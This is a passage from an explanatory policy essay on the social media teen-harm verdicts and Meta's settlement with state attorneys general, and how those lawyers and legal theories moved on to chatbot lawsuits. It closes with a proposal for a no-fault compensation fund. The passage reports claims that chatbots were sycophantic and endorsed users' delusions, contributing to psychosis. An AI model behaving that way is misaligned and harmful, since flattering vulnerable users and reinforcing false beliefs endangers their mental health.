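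Neither verdict concerned a death or conclusively proved that social media harms teenagers in general. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta and YouTube have both appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, eight days into a trial in Oakland, California, and before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. It admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion. Of this, $12 billion is guaranteed, and the states can spend it on programs such as after-school activities and mental health services. Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar limits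 and payments. Some reports give a total of $18 billion because they include a separate agreement with Texas (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

Meta's settlement requires it to block teenagers' access between midnight and 6 a.m. and limit them to two hours a day unless a parent changes the limit (Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). Meta must also offer an unpersonalized feed and, within a year, be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart. An independent auditor will have access to internal data, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never learn how well the changes work.

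Even supporters had doubts about the deal. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson (*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, 2026) that it included many protections her group had fought for, but she would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could hear more evidence. Another expert expected few teenagers to choose the alternative feed, because people rarely change default settings. Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objected to age checks, which affect adults too.

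The payments that depend on rivals are a more unusual side effect. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok soon made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor, told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that he saw the Meta agreement as a "Trojan horse", partly because it could keep out new platforms that don't depend on holding users' attention.

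Bereaved families get no direct payment from the states' settlement, but they can still sue. Meta settled one private lawsuit during jury selection on October 30, 2026 (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled with two teenagers three days later (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). No one yet knows whether any of these deals has made teenagers healthier.

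### What carried over to chatbots

Chatbot plaintiffs have drawn on many of the same lawyers, advocacy groups and legislators as this campaign. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law work on both social media and chatbot cases, and Common Sense Media and Fairplay campaign on both issues. Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn, who wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, questioned the chatbot parents in 2025. The committee that approved their bill in August 2026 advanced chatbot legislation in the same session (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Mothers Against Media Addiction, which has lobbied on chatbot bills, is modeled on MADD.

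The main legal argument against social media platforms was also reused against chatbot companies. Lawyers had learned to sue platforms over features that kept children online, not over what other users posted. Bernard and Hendrix call the eight states' claims about OpenAI's sycophancy highly reminiscent of the social media cases. Florida had already sued, so nine state courts may now consider much the same claims in parallel. A proposed federal class action over children's data, filed the day before the eight states sued, also follows the pattern of the complaints against Meta.

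Families suing chatbot companies can expect some of the same defenses. Before the second round of Los Angeles trials, social media companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360, *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). The legal theory also has limits, as a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

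| Campaign | Certainty of cause | Possible defendants | Speed | Remedy won | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driving | Very high | Drunk drivers, and bars in some states | Four years to a federal law | Drinking age of 21 | Limits on young adults who don't drink and drive |
| Antidepressants | Good for suicidal thoughts and behavior, unproven for deaths | Drug companies | 13 years from the first hearing | Boxed warning | Less treatment, with a disputed effect on suicides |
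| Whooping-cough vaccine | Weak, and weaker after genetic tests | Manufacturers, then mainly a federal fund | Four years to a federal law | No-fault compensation | Fewer rights to sue |
| Social media | Disputed | Platforms | No federal law after four years, but a large settlement three years after states sued | Time limits, age checks and money for states | More data collection, and possibly less competition |
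| Chatbots | Fairly good for worsening delusions, weak for starting illness | AI companies | About a year from Megan Garcia's suit to California's first law | State laws, mostly for minors, and company safeguards | Less privacy, and distress for some attached users |

### What the cases support

Four campaigns are too few to prove a general rule about victims' movements, and these four are famous partly because each won something. A fair sample would include failed campaigns that few people remember. These four can still show what has gone wrong before.

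The drunk-driving and antidepressant cases show why it is important to study whether a remedy works, as well as what caused the harm. States changed their drinking ages at different times, so researchers could measure the effect. Chatbot laws also differ by state, so researchers could compare crisis admissions among teenagers in New York and in states without a similar law, if they began collecting data before New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A federal law that replaced the state laws would prevent that comparison.

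Experience with the antidepressant warning also suggests counting the people who lose help because of a rule. If a teenager can no longer talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, it matters whether she talks to a counselor instead or to nobody. A company's count of blocked conversations or hotline referrals would not show which happened.

The FDA also had the advantage that drug companies had to run trials before selling their drugs. Those trials were flawed, but the agency could pool their results when families raised the alarm. No American regulator has comparable trials of chatbots. The testing before release that the parents demand would help, provided the tests followed people for long enough and companies published the results.

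### No-fault compensation when the cause is uncertain

The vaccine program offers a way to help families before scientists agree on the cause. Suppose 1,000 people became psychotic after heavy chatbot use, and the chatbot caused 100 of the cases, but nobody could tell which. In an ordinary lawsuit, each person would have to show that the chatbot was more likely than not to blame. Because the chance that it was to blame would be only 10% in each case, all 1,000 could lose. A no-fault fund that paid all 1,000 people $200,000 each would compensate everyone the chatbot had harmed. It would cost $200 million, or 25 cents for each of 800 million users, but $180 million of that would go to people the chatbot had not harmed.

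Whether that is worth it depends partly on what claimants give up. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars suits over a vaccine's design. The chatbot suits mainly allege design defects, and they may be families' only way to obtain companies' internal records. Congress accepted the trade for vaccines because it wanted nearly every child vaccinated and manufacturers were leaving the market. AI companies show no sign of leaving, so lawmakers have much less reason to protect them from suits. They could instead let each person choose between a payment and a lawsuit.

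A flat tax would also give companies little reason to make chatbots safer. Lawmakers could set a higher rate for models that do badly in independent tests, such as long conversations with simulated delusional users. If claimants consent, the fund could also give their chat logs and medical records to researchers, who rarely get both.

The hardest part would be writing the table of injuries. It might cover a hospital admission for psychosis within a set number of days after a chatbot endorsed the patient's delusion. That would be fairly easy to check, but it would exclude Allan Brooks, who recovered without going to hospital. A looser definition would include him, but also many people whose distress had little to do with a chatbot. The vaccine program's officials faced a similar choice and narrowed their definition of brain injury in 1995, as evidence against the original claims accumulated.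 A chatbot fund would need the same power to narrow or widen its table.
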